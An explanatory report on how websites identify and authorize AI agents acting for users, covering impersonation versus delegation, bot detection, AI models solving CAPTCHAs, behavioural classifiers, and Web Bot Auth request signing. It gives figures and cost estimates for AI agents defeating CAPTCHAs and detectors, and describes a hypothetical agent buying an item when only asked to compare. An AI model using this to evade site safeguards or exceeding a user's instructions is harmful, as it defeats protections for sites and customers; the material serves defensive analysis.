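# Identity and authorization for autonomous agents on networks built for human users

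## What changes when software acts for people online?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Agents that browse the web, log in to accounts and buy things became mass-market products in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent for the general public on September 8, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. These agents handle everyday errands. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

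When an agent acts for someone online, it involves a principal (the person or organization it acts for), an operator (the company or person that runs it) and a site (the website or online service that receives the request and decides whether to serve it). Automated programs (bots) have visited sites since the early web, but traditionally their owners also directed them, as when a search engine's crawler collects pages for the search engine. Lee points out in *The age of agents*, an article for the network company Cloudflare, that individual users now direct bots that somebody else owns. A site therefore has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent or a person, whom the agent acts for, and whether it is keeping to what that person allowed, although the designers of most sites' defences assumed that a person would be present.

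### One purchase, three ways

Suppose Ana buys a kettle online herself. Her browser sends the shop a request for a page. The request includes the internet address (IP address) to reply to, which belongs to a home broadband company. It also includes a line of text naming her browser and operating system, but any program can send any text there, so the line isn't proof of either. Small programs on the page then run in her browser and can report her screen size, fonts and pointer movements.

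Ana logs in to an online shop with a password. The web's basic protocol treats each request separately, so the shop's server answers the login with a session cookie, a long random string that it has matched to Ana's account. Her browser stores the string and sends it back with every later request. The server treats anyone who sends the string as Ana. At the checkout she enters a card number, and her bank may ask her to confirm the payment on her phone. The shop records the account, address, device and time. If she later disputes the charge, that record is most of the shop's evidence.

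Now Ana gives the job to a local agent, which works through a browser or program on her own device, such as the Claude or Codex extension for Chrome. The agent reads the page, clicks, and fills in the form. Its requests come from her home IP address and usual browser, with the cookie from her last login, so the shop receives almost exactly what it received before, though the pace and pointer movement may differ.

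A hosted agent runs on the operator's computers instead of the user's. Muse, for example, uses a browser on a virtual computer in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of Muse requests in a sample taken by the security company DataDome came from cloud and content-delivery networks. The shop therefore receives a request from a data centre, sent by a browser it has no record of, followed by a correct password. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. US subscribers can also complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet once they approve them. Ana gives that approval to OpenAI on a screen the shop does not control. If the dot logs in to the shop, the session cookie is stored on OpenAI's machine, not Ana's.

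Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats hosted agents as intermediaries that leave the site with little or no view of the user. VPNs and other proxies had the same effect years ago, but sites could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that these measures stop working once most traffic comes through agents, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). On current figures (below), agents are still far from carrying most traffic.

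### Impersonation, delegation and the tools for each

If either agent logs in as Ana, the shop's account records show only Ana. This is called impersonation, which means that an agent uses a person's own login or session, so only the person is visible to the site. The word doesn't imply bad intent here, since Ana asked the agent to do this. The alternative is delegation, in which a principal grants an agent part of their authority and both remain visible to the site. An assistant who uses the boss's bank card and PIN is impersonating the boss, while an assistant with a signed letter of authority is a delegate.

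South (2025) argues that agents should act with authority delegated by their users instead of impersonating them. When an agent's actions look the same as its user's, nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. The paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

Some tools for delegation already exist. When a calendar app asks to read Ana's email, her email provider shows her a consent screen and, if she agrees, issues the app an access token, a short piece of data that a program presents to show it has been granted certain permissions. A token can be much more limited than a password. It might allow reading but not sending, and expire after an hour. But South notes that agents which operate a site's visible pages bypass these controls entirely. Tokens control access to the programming interface, or API, that a site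 provides for software, while an agent with a browser and a password uses the pages built for people.

Cookies and ordinary access tokens share a weakness, which is that anyone who copies one can use it. Digital signatures avoid this. A program generates two very large numbers together: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can hand to anyone. To sign a message it runs a calculation on the message and the private key:

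signature = Sign(private key, message)

Anyone with the public key can compute Verify(public key, message, signature). This returns "true" only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing a single character makes the check fail. Deriving the private key from the public key should take more computing power than anyone has. An eavesdropper can copy a signed message but cannot sign a new one, and a timestamp inside the message limits the usefulness of resending it.

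A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the message. Linking the key to a company's name requires a separate list or certificate that the checker trusts, and the signature is no evidence that the signer is honest.

### The human limits that defences rely on

Sites can be open to strangers partly because strangers are slow, get bored and can only be in one place. Gradient's *The Web Is Too Human for Agents* (2026) describes many of the checks that depend on these limits. Gradient invests in companies that help agents log in, so it has a reason to stress the obstacles, but the mechanisms it describes are standard. The table adds two points from Cloudflare's argument, about fatigue and advertising.

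| Human limit | What relies on it | What an agent does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rate limits, which cap requests over a period; prices charged per user | Carries out thousands of tasks a day on one login |
| Fatigue | Session timeouts, which log out a user who has walked away; tedious steps that put off abusers | Runs all night and tolerates the tedium |
| One place | "Impossible travel" alarms; reputation scores for IP addresses | Works from data centres, possibly on several continents |
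| One device | Device fingerprints, which recognize a machine by traits such as its fonts and graphics | Arrives in a cloud browser unlike its principal's own |
| Eyes and hands | CAPTCHA puzzles; scoring of mouse movements and typing rhythm | Reads the page as data and can simulate the movements |
| Attention | Free pages that advertising pays for | Takes the text while nobody looks at the advertisement |

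These checks can now raise false alarms and miss real abuse. An impossible-travel alarm goes off when one account logs in from New York and then from Singapore 20 minutes later, because no traveller moves that fast. If Ana logs in from New York and her hosted agent logs in from a Singapore data centre, she triggers the alarm even though nobody has stolen anything. Her local agent would not trigger it, even if it were emptying her account, because it logs in from her location.

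A site can lose the advertising income that paid for a page even when the agent visiting it is doing exactly what its principal wants. This is a different sort of problem because there is no attack to detect.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A shop that receives Ana's order might want to know whether a person is present, which software sent the request, whom that software acts for, and what it may do. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) give policymakers a similar list, which omits presence and adds how long the permission lasts and whether anyone can revoke it. Engineers distinguish authentication, checking that a party is who or what it says it is, from authorization, deciding what an authenticated or anonymous party may do. South further separates authenticating the agent from authenticating the user, because both are needed. The shop's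 four questions need separate answers, since a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

A CAPTCHA tries to test presence, meaning whether a human is there. A thief who types in Ana's stolen password passes because the thief is human, but the shop learns nothing about whose authority that person has.

Suppose a shop knows for certain that a request comes from a Muse agent. More than 10 million people had set up Muse agents by late October 2026, so the shop still doesn't know which of them is the customer, or whether that customer tends to dispute every charge.

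Knowing the principal also doesn't establish what the agent may do. The cookie points to Ana's account, and Ana did send the agent, but she asked it to compare kettles and it bought one. The cookie doesn't record which of these she authorized.

A token could record Ana's permission for her agent to make, for example, one purchase of up to $80 from this shop before Friday. That would clearly define the agent's authority, but the shop still could not tell whether Ana was watching. If someone had copied the token, the shop might not even know whether her agent or a thief's script had presented it.

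Websites often misidentify automated visitors. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace that failed to notice 414,210 visits by bots testing stolen passwords because the bots posed as an AI agent. It also describes a real agent that passed as an ordinary desktop browser. A site that relied on how visitors presented themselves would have misclassified both.

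### How much agent traffic there is

Muse has the best-documented user numbers. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports Meta's October 21 statement that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, which would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports similar usage from internal data: within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week. OpenAI first offered Dots to Pro subscribers and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2, too recently for the traffic figures here to reflect the change.

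Headline figures for automated traffic mostly count bots other than agents acting for people. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* distinguishes crawlers and scrapers, which copy pages for search indexes or AI training, from assistants, which fetch a page to answer a user's question, and agents, which use an actual web browser to complete a task for a person. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) includes all of these, and every other kind of bot, when it says that more than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* gives Cloudflare's share as nearly 58% of webpage requests. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) takes its figure from the data company 51Degrees, and it covers bots that harvest content.

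The label "AI agent" can also mislead. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers made about half of them. Agentic browsers, DataDome's category for software like Muse, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. That is under 1% of the quarter's monthly average of about 8 billion "AI agent" requests.

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) provides the best measurement of the share of visitors who are agents. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, 0.2% were agents browsing for a person and 44% were bots. Excluding the bots, agents made up 0.35% of visitors, or about 1 in 300. The 44% is lower than Cloudflare's figure largely because Packer counted only browsers that run JavaScript, the programs in web pages, and so left out the simplest bots.

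The sample is small and may not be representative, since it covers a few dozen customers of a young detection service who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. The service also counts only the agents it recognizes, so it records a local agent that passes for its owner as a person, and the true share is probably higher. Still, Packer sells agent detection and has no commercial reason to report a small number. As a rough cross-check, Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, which Packer calculates is less than one a day per project.

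Agent traffic is growing very fast from this small base. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot defences, recorded 2.6 times as much of it in October as in September, and roughly eight times as much as in August. Muse accounted for 59% of October's requests and three OpenAI products for about 30%. Growth during a launch season is a poor guide to later growth. At October's pace, agents would go from 0.2% to more than half of all visitors in seven months if other traffic held steady.

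Estimates of how often agents reach a checkout vary widely. In HUMAN's October data, 1.9% of agent requests reached a checkout and 85% went to product and search pages. In Clarity's data, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form. Much of the gap probably comes from the units, since a single session can involve dozens of page requests, with only one or two at checkout. The samples also differ, since Clarity's covered only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and ended on September 9, the day after Muse launched.

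Agents already appear where sites are most careful about identity. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports third-quarter data from the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs. More than 65% of the company's customers had encountered agents at logins, registrations, checkouts or similar points. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, the agent offered no verified identity.

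## How well can websites tell software from people?

Few agents give a site any verified identity, so the site usually has to infer whether a visitor is a person or software. Some agents now sign their requests, but signing is voluntary, and someone testing stolen passwords has no reason to do it. Without a signature, sites rely on indirect signs that used to go along with being human, such as a home internet connection, slow reading, or the ability to spot a bus in a photograph.

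### What each method measures

The simplest check is to read the user-agent string, an unverified line in each request that names the browser and operating system. This works for search crawlers, whose owners want sites to recognize them. It is little help in identifying agents, because many run Chrome or a closely related browser and so send an ordinary-looking string even when they aren't trying to hide.

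IP reputation scores an internet address by who owns it and what has come from it before. A data-centre address that has sent spam scores badly, and a home connection with no history of abuse scores well. Everyone behind an address shares its score, and a university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address. An agent running on its owner's home computer gets the home connection's good score, while one hosted in a data centre gets the data centre's bad score regardless of who it is working for.

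A person reading a website won't reach a rate limit of, say, 60 pages a minute. The limit counts pages per address or account, so it catches a crude scraper but misses a large job split across a thousand machines.

Proof-of-work pages make the visitor's browser do a calculation before the site serves the real page. The site sends a random string c and a difficulty d, and the browser tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until

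Hash(c, n) begins with d zero bits

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random, so trial and error is the only practical way to find n. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^d, so the browser needs 2^d tries on average, while the site checks the answer with one hash. At d = 20 that is about a million tries, which take about one second on a machine that computes a million hashes a second and ten seconds on a phone a tenth as fast. The puzzle measures only computing effort, so an agent's browser can solve it as easily as Ana's can.

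Browser fingerprinting recognizes a device by traits such as its fonts, but it can also expose contradictions. In the *FP-Agent* tests (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), one agent's browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, yet the agent pasted text with a keyboard shortcut that Macs don't use.

Behavioural scoring measures how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. A statistical model turns these measurements into a score, and the site sets the lowest score it will accept. Version 3 of Google's reCAPTCHA works this way, giving each visitor a score between 0.0 (probably a bot) and 1.0 (probably a person) without showing a puzzle.

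A CAPTCHA, or "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", sets a task that a computer can generate and grade but supposedly cannot do. The common reCAPTCHA v2 starts with a box labeled "I'm not a robot". When the visitor ticks it, Google's software assesses the browser's traits, cookies and history. If the result is doubtful, the visitor has to pick out the squares that contain, for example, motorcycles.

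### How CAPTCHAs lost their edge

In 2010 software was still bad at solving CAPTCHAs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested a program written for reCAPTCHA, which then used distorted words. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, when people solved 75% to 90%. Sites could also change their puzzles faster than programmers could write new solvers. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs could still distinguish computers from humans, although spammers could pay humans to solve them.

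By 2023, programs had overtaken people at solving some common CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types found on popular websites. On reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, people took 15 to 26 seconds and got 81% right, while the best published program took 17.5 seconds and got 85% right. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and agreed with one another on only 50% to 84% of answers, depending on the style, while a program took less than a second and got 99.8% right. The figures for programs come from earlier papers rather than a test on the same puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the gap on distorted text is large.

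In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) ran a program against Google's own demonstration page. It passed every time, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier programs. It needed an average of 2.7 rounds of puzzles, while a human tester needed 3.5 under the same conditions. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and a single human tester is too few to show that people and programs do equally well in general. The study's more durable finding is that much of reCAPTCHA's test was a check on whether Google's software had seen a plausible person in that browser before. A browser with an established user's cookies and history faced 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 8.4 for one without them.

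General-purpose agents were slower to catch up than these purpose-built programs. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 benchmark of 20 puzzle types, people scored 93.3% and every agent scored well below that. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten simulated puzzle types. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74% and GPT-5.4 averaged 70%. The two benchmarks use different puzzles, so comparing their results doesn't give an exact measure of a year's progress. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since.

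The most worrying result for sites came in September 2026, when Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. They used fresh browsers with no history, which Google's software rates least trustworthy. Half of the successful sessions took under a minute.

Oddly, the same models solved only 58% of one puzzle type and 43.5% of the other when Sivakorn and Gottlieb marked them strictly on saved examples. Part of the explanation is that Google marks more leniently. The rest is that a CAPTCHA has to allow second attempts, because people get so many wrong. A solver that succeeds with probability p on each independent try succeeds at least once in k tries with probability

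1 − (1 − p)^k

A program that solves each challenge with probability 0.435 has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Real sessions are more complicated because Google may require several correct answers in a row, but any system lenient enough to admit people who are right 81% of the time will also admit a mediocre program.

The failed sessions had typically gone through 20 puzzles, the most the experiment allowed. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this to Google's background scoring, which kept rating the sessions as suspicious whatever the answers were. Song and colleagues found something similar in simulation. On eight of their puzzle types, they also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with someone working out the puzzle. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score was Gemini's 45%. So the trouble programs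 still have with CAPTCHAs comes mostly from checks other than the puzzle itself.

### Do agents behave differently from people?

In the laboratory, websites can tell software from people very well. Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum) and ran each of seven agents through it about 1,000 times. They also had 56 undergraduates do the same tasks on their own computers. A program in the page recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a human or as a specific one of the seven agents.

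They scored it with F1, which combines precision (how many of the visits given a label really belong to it) and recall (how many of the visits that belong to it get the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier using only browser features scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, because a local agent uses its owner's real browser and different agents on the same computer can look identical. A classifier using only behaviour scored 0.999. Students typed slowly and unevenly, while the agents either pasted text or pressed keys milliseconds apart. The agents' pointers also jumped straight to whatever they clicked, instead of travelling across the page as the students' did.

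These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since the classifier had seen the same agents doing the same tasks during training. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task it hadn't seen, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and above 0.93 with the browser features added. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, by which time an agent may have finished its task, and the agents it was tested on were not trying to hide.

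Detectors that sites already have may do much worse, partly because their designers planned for only two categories, humans and bots. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained two detectors of this kind and found that they took 34.5% and 39.1% of real agents for humans. When a third category was added for agents, none were taken for humans in any of the 30 runs. Two measurements of pointer behaviour were enough to find every agent, including disguised ones. Choudhary says this signal comes from the software that drives the browser, not from AI reasoning. An operator could therefore remove it with an update, perhaps unintentionally.

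Wang and colleagues also tested a real product by switching on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and running the seven agents again. Six finished their tasks. Cloudflare probably stopped the seventh, Manus, because it identified itself; Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of bots that do so. This isn't a fair test of commercial detection in general, since companies sell much more elaborate systems and Cloudflare's controls mainly target crawlers, but the free plan is what a small shop is likely to have. Both studies came out before Muse and Dots launched, so their accuracy figures may not apply to the agents that now make up most of the traffic.

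### When the flagged visitors are innocent

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the visits it flags. Suppose a shop gets 1,000,000 visits, of which 50,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive visits and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 57,000 visits, of which 9,500, or about 17%, are not abusive.

The detector catches 47,500 abusive visits, but it also flags 1% of the 950,000 innocent ones, which is 9,500. So one in six of the 57,000 flagged visits is innocent.

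Now suppose only 5,000 visits are abusive and the detector is exactly as good as before. It catches 4,750 of them and flags 9,950 innocent visits. Of 14,700 flagged visits, 9,950 are innocent, or about two in three. In general, if a share p of visits is abusive, the detector catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

innocent share of flagged visits = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

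When p is small, innocent visits outnumber abusive ones by so much that even a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. To get back to roughly one in six in the second case, the shop would have to cut its false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1%. It can usually do this by flagging only the most suspicious visits, but then it misses more of the abuse.

The calculation assumes that every innocent visitor has the same 1% chance of being falsely flagged. But if the detector works by recognizing automation, it will flag nearly all the agents that customers send to buy something.

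At the 0.2% share Packer measured, agents would account for 2,000 of the million visits. If the detector flags 95% of them, as it does with abusive bots, the innocent share of flagged visits in the case with 50,000 abusive visits rises from 17% to 19%, which a shop could probably tolerate. If agents grew to 5% of visits, the detector would flag 47,500 of their visits along with 9,000 visits by people. More than half of the flagged visits would then be innocent, and a detector that was better at spotting automation would flag even more of the agents.

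For most of the web's history, sites could treat automated traffic as a rough sign of abuse, because customers visited in person and bulk abuse was automated. When a customer sends an agent to buy a kettle, a detector can correctly identify the agent as software, but the shop loses a sale if it blocks it. In 2026, some sites unintentionally blocked their own customers' agents.

Choudhary's third category doesn't solve this, because Ana and a thief may be using the same product, and pointer movements don't show who an agent is acting for.

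### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

Defenders can reasonably reply that a detector is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it makes abuse cost more than it earns. Motoyama and colleagues made this argument in 2010 and supported it with price data.

They spent about five months as customers of eight services that sold human CAPTCHA solving. Prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and at seven of the eight services at least 86% of answers were correct. The workers themselves commonly earned 50 cents to $1 per thousand, down from as much as $10 in 2007. (Pay seems to have stayed low. In an undated post, F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, the security company describes a trial that paid about 40 cents per thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.)

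At $1 per thousand, getting past the CAPTCHA on a new email account costs a spammer a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues took an estimate that each spam message earned about $0.00001. The spammer then has to send about 100 messages before the account pays for itself:

$0.001 / $0.00001 = 100

A spammer loses money if the email provider closes an account before it earns back what the spammer spent to create it. On this view, the CAPTCHA is one of several layers of defense, and its purpose is to add a little to the spammer's loss on each closed account.

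The argument depends on the price of a solution, and there are newer figures for it. Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured two of them and cite a third, from a 2025 system that used a paid AI model.

| Year | Solver | Price per 1,000 puzzles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | People, cheapest services | $1 | About 87% |
| 2010 | People, dearest service | $20 | About 89% |
| 2025 | Paid AI model | $24 | 61%, across 26 puzzle types |
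| 2026 | General AI assistant | $150 or $268, depending on the puzzle | 95.5% or 50.5% |
| 2026 | Free models on a laptop | Electricity only | 92.6% of live sessions |

For a while, using AI cost more than paying people. The 2025 system cost $24 per thousand attempts, or about $40 per thousand correct answers, while people had done the job for $1 fifteen years earlier. The assistant that Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested cost even more and was often too slow to finish before the reCAPTCHA session expired, after about two minutes. From these results alone, a defender could have concluded that AI changed little.

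The free models have no usage fee, but an attacker still has to pay for electricity and a laptop. Electricity comes to less than a cent per thousand sessions. At the measured speeds, one laptop running one session at a time would pass reCAPTCHA about 830 times a day, so a $500 laptop that lasted two years would add about 80 cents per thousand, close to the 2010 price of human labour. Running several sessions at once would lower that. An attacker also needs a supply of internet addresses, and Google might respond differently to a million sessions than it did to 500. A reCAPTCHA pass seems to cost an attacker at most about what it did in 2010, and quite possibly far less.

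How much a CAPTCHA protects a site depends on what an attacker gains from each attempt. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, if one stolen password in a thousand works, the CAPTCHA makes password testing unprofitable only if a working account is worth less than $1. That may well be enough to protect the comment section of a little-read blog, but it won't deter someone buying up concert tickets to resell at a $50 profit.

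Proof of work does worse by the same measure. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, a thousand one-second challenges cost about 1 cent. To match even the $1 per thousand that human CAPTCHA solving costs, each challenge would have to run for 90 seconds, for customers as well as bots. Proof of work makes more sense against companies that copy pages in bulk, since each page is worth little to them, but even then one-second challenges on 100 million pages would cost only about $1,100.

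The defenders' argument holds up better for checks that use up something scarce. Motoyama and colleagues mention that Google had begun to require text-message confirmation from suspicious new accounts. Gmail accounts had sold for about $8 per thousand on the black market, but afterwards they became hard to buy at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the argument, since phone numbers are harder to get than correct CAPTCHA answers. Behavioural scoring may also be expensive for attackers to defeat, but this is harder to judge because nobody has published prices for defeating it that are comparable with those for CAPTCHAs.

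### What the checks cost people

These defences also take up customers' time, and for CAPTCHAs that time may be worth more than attackers pay to get past them. An image puzzle takes a person about 20 seconds. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time is worth 4 cents, or $40 per thousand puzzles, which is 40 times what a spammer paid in 2010. Most people see an image puzzle only occasionally, and ticking a box takes three or four seconds, but a great many people have to complete these tests.

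In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) put reCAPTCHA v2 on a live account service at the University of California, Irvine, and timed more than 3,600 users over 13 months. From this they estimated that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. The estimate is rough because it relies on an old figure of 100 million users a day, which they assumed had stayed constant since 2010. They concluded that the system has "an immense cost and no security". The cost does seem immense, but "no security" is an overstatement, since the background scoring still stopped some of Sivakorn and Gottlieb's sessions.

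Sites also lose visitors who give up on CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up to the 1,400-person study, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that 174 of 574 participants quit before finishing. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants had to solve ten puzzles for a small payment, so a shop should expect to lose some customers to a single CAPTCHA, but not 30%.

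CAPTCHAs burden some people more than others. Solving times rose by 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Bursztein and colleagues reported in *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) that non-native English speakers were slower, and less accurate on puzzles that assumed English. People who clear their cookies for privacy probably face more puzzles too, judging by how much browser history mattered in Plesner's experiment. Privacy-preserving tokens, which let a browser prove it has already passed a check elsewhere, might spare them some of those puzzles.

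CAPTCHAs are hardest for blind people, many of whom cannot solve image puzzles. The usual alternative is to transcribe a recording, so someone who can neither see the pictures nor hear the recording cannot pass. Bursztein and colleagues singled out audio CAPTCHAs as particularly difficult. In their study, audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Plesner and colleagues note that reCAPTCHA limits how many audio puzzles one user can solve because programs learned to solve them too.

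Behavioural scoring removes the puzzle but may create a less visible version of the same problem. Many blind people navigate by keyboard with a screen reader, so their pointer doesn't travel across the page. People who dictate enter whole phrases at once. The same habits separated agents from students in the FP-Agent study, but a group of 56 undergraduates can't show how often a detector would mistake people who use assistive software for agents. In the worked example, the shop flagged 1% of innocent visits. If those flags fall mostly on people who use assistive software, the shop will flag the same customers repeatedly. Some of them might well prefer to send an agent to a shop they find hard to use, but the shop's detector would probably flag the agent too.

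## What does a signed request prove?

A signed request gives a site firmer evidence about an agent than pointer movements or an internet address. Web Bot Auth is the proposed internet standard for signing requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

They argue that the older ways of identifying bots are too weak or too laborious. Anyone can copy a user-agent string. A list of IP addresses is hard to interpret when the agent's operator rents machines from a cloud company, which owns the addresses. A password shared with each site would be safer, but an agent that might visit any site would need to arrange one with all of them. With signatures, the agent and the site need no previous contact.

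### How signing works

The operator generates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory, which is a small file at a standard location on its own domain, so any site that knows the domain can find the key.

For each request, the agent signs a short text made from parts of that request. The method comes from HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. Suppose Ana's hosted agent asks a shop for a kettle's page, and its operator owns the domain agent.example. The request might look like this, with the long codes cut short:

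| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| `GET /kettles/42` | Asks for the kettle's page |
| `Host: shop.example` | Names the site |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="agent.example"` | Names the domain with the key directory (a real request gives a full https address) |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | Lists the signed parts: the method (GET), the site, the page and the Signature-Agent entry |
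| `created=1790000000; expires=1790000060` | Makes the signature valid for one minute (the times are in seconds since the start of 1970) |
| `keyid="poqkLGiy..."` | Gives a fingerprint of the public key, so the shop can pick the right one from the directory |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | Marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature: sig=:RdNFx5Bj...:` | Carries the signature itself |

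The shop reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which also confirms that the file came from agent.example. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint. Then it rebuilds the signed text from the request, uses the key to check the signature against that text, and makes sure the signature hasn't expired. The shop keeps a copy of the key so it doesn't have to fetch the directory every time. Many shops would leave all this to a company like Cloudflare, whose servers receive visitors' requests before the shop's own servers do.

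The shop has to remember which directory each key came from. If it looked keys up by fingerprint alone, an attacker could publish a key on their own domain and make one request that correctly named that domain as the directory, so that the shop stored the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but name agent.example as the directory. The shop would find the stored key, verify the signature, and hold agent.example responsible for what the attacker did next. The operator of agent.example couldn't detect this, because the shop would never contact its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the directory and key as a pair.

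Sometimes the shop can't complete the check, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend treating this as a separate result, neither verified nor invalid, and falling back on the shop's other bot checks.

### What the shop learns

A successful check shows that someone holding a key published by agent.example signed those parts of the request. The shop can recognize the same party on later visits, even if the agent moves to another cloud provider or the operator replaces its keys. It can rate-limit agent.example, group its visits in the logs, or block it, much as it would with an IP address, but without affecting unrelated users who share the address.

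That is useful, but it only partly tells the shop which software sent the request, and it doesn't answer the shop's other questions. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it.

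The draft also leaves out the user, partly for privacy. A key tied to one person would let every site track that person, so Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a product. A site may therefore see all the customers of a large operator under one name. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, rules out authenticating the end user. Operators can add information about the user by other means, such as the Hashed User ID that Rijo describes, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

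Adding more signatures to a request doesn't amount to a grant of authority. In one example in the draft, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature over the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent had authorized the browser to act for it or whether Alice had asked for a kettle.

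A signed request doesn't even prove that the sender is an AI agent. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use the same signed identity. This matters to a site that welcomes agents but doesn't want junk, because a script can send thousands of submissions for almost nothing, while an agent uses paid model time on each. Xu and Li propose testing for a language model with reading-comprehension questions whose details change every time. Eight models answered 96.5% of them correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that companies bill for).

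This may not be much of a deterrent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a thousand tests would cost a spammer about $1.65, close to the lowest price for human CAPTCHA solving in 2010. A spammer could also use a model to answer the test and a script to do everything else.

### Replay, stolen keys and new names

Someone who copies a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. The possible damage depends on what the agent signed. The draft requires the agent to sign only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. Until the signature expires, anyone with a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site, including one that submits a form. Signing the method and page address prevents most of this. But form contents remain unprotected unless the agent also signs a digest of them, which the draft doesn't require.

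A thief needs a copy of a signed request before reusing it. Encryption protects requests in transit, so copies are more likely to leak from systems that handle the decrypted request, such as a proxy server or a badly secured log. A copy leaked from one shop is useless at another because the signature covers the shop's name.

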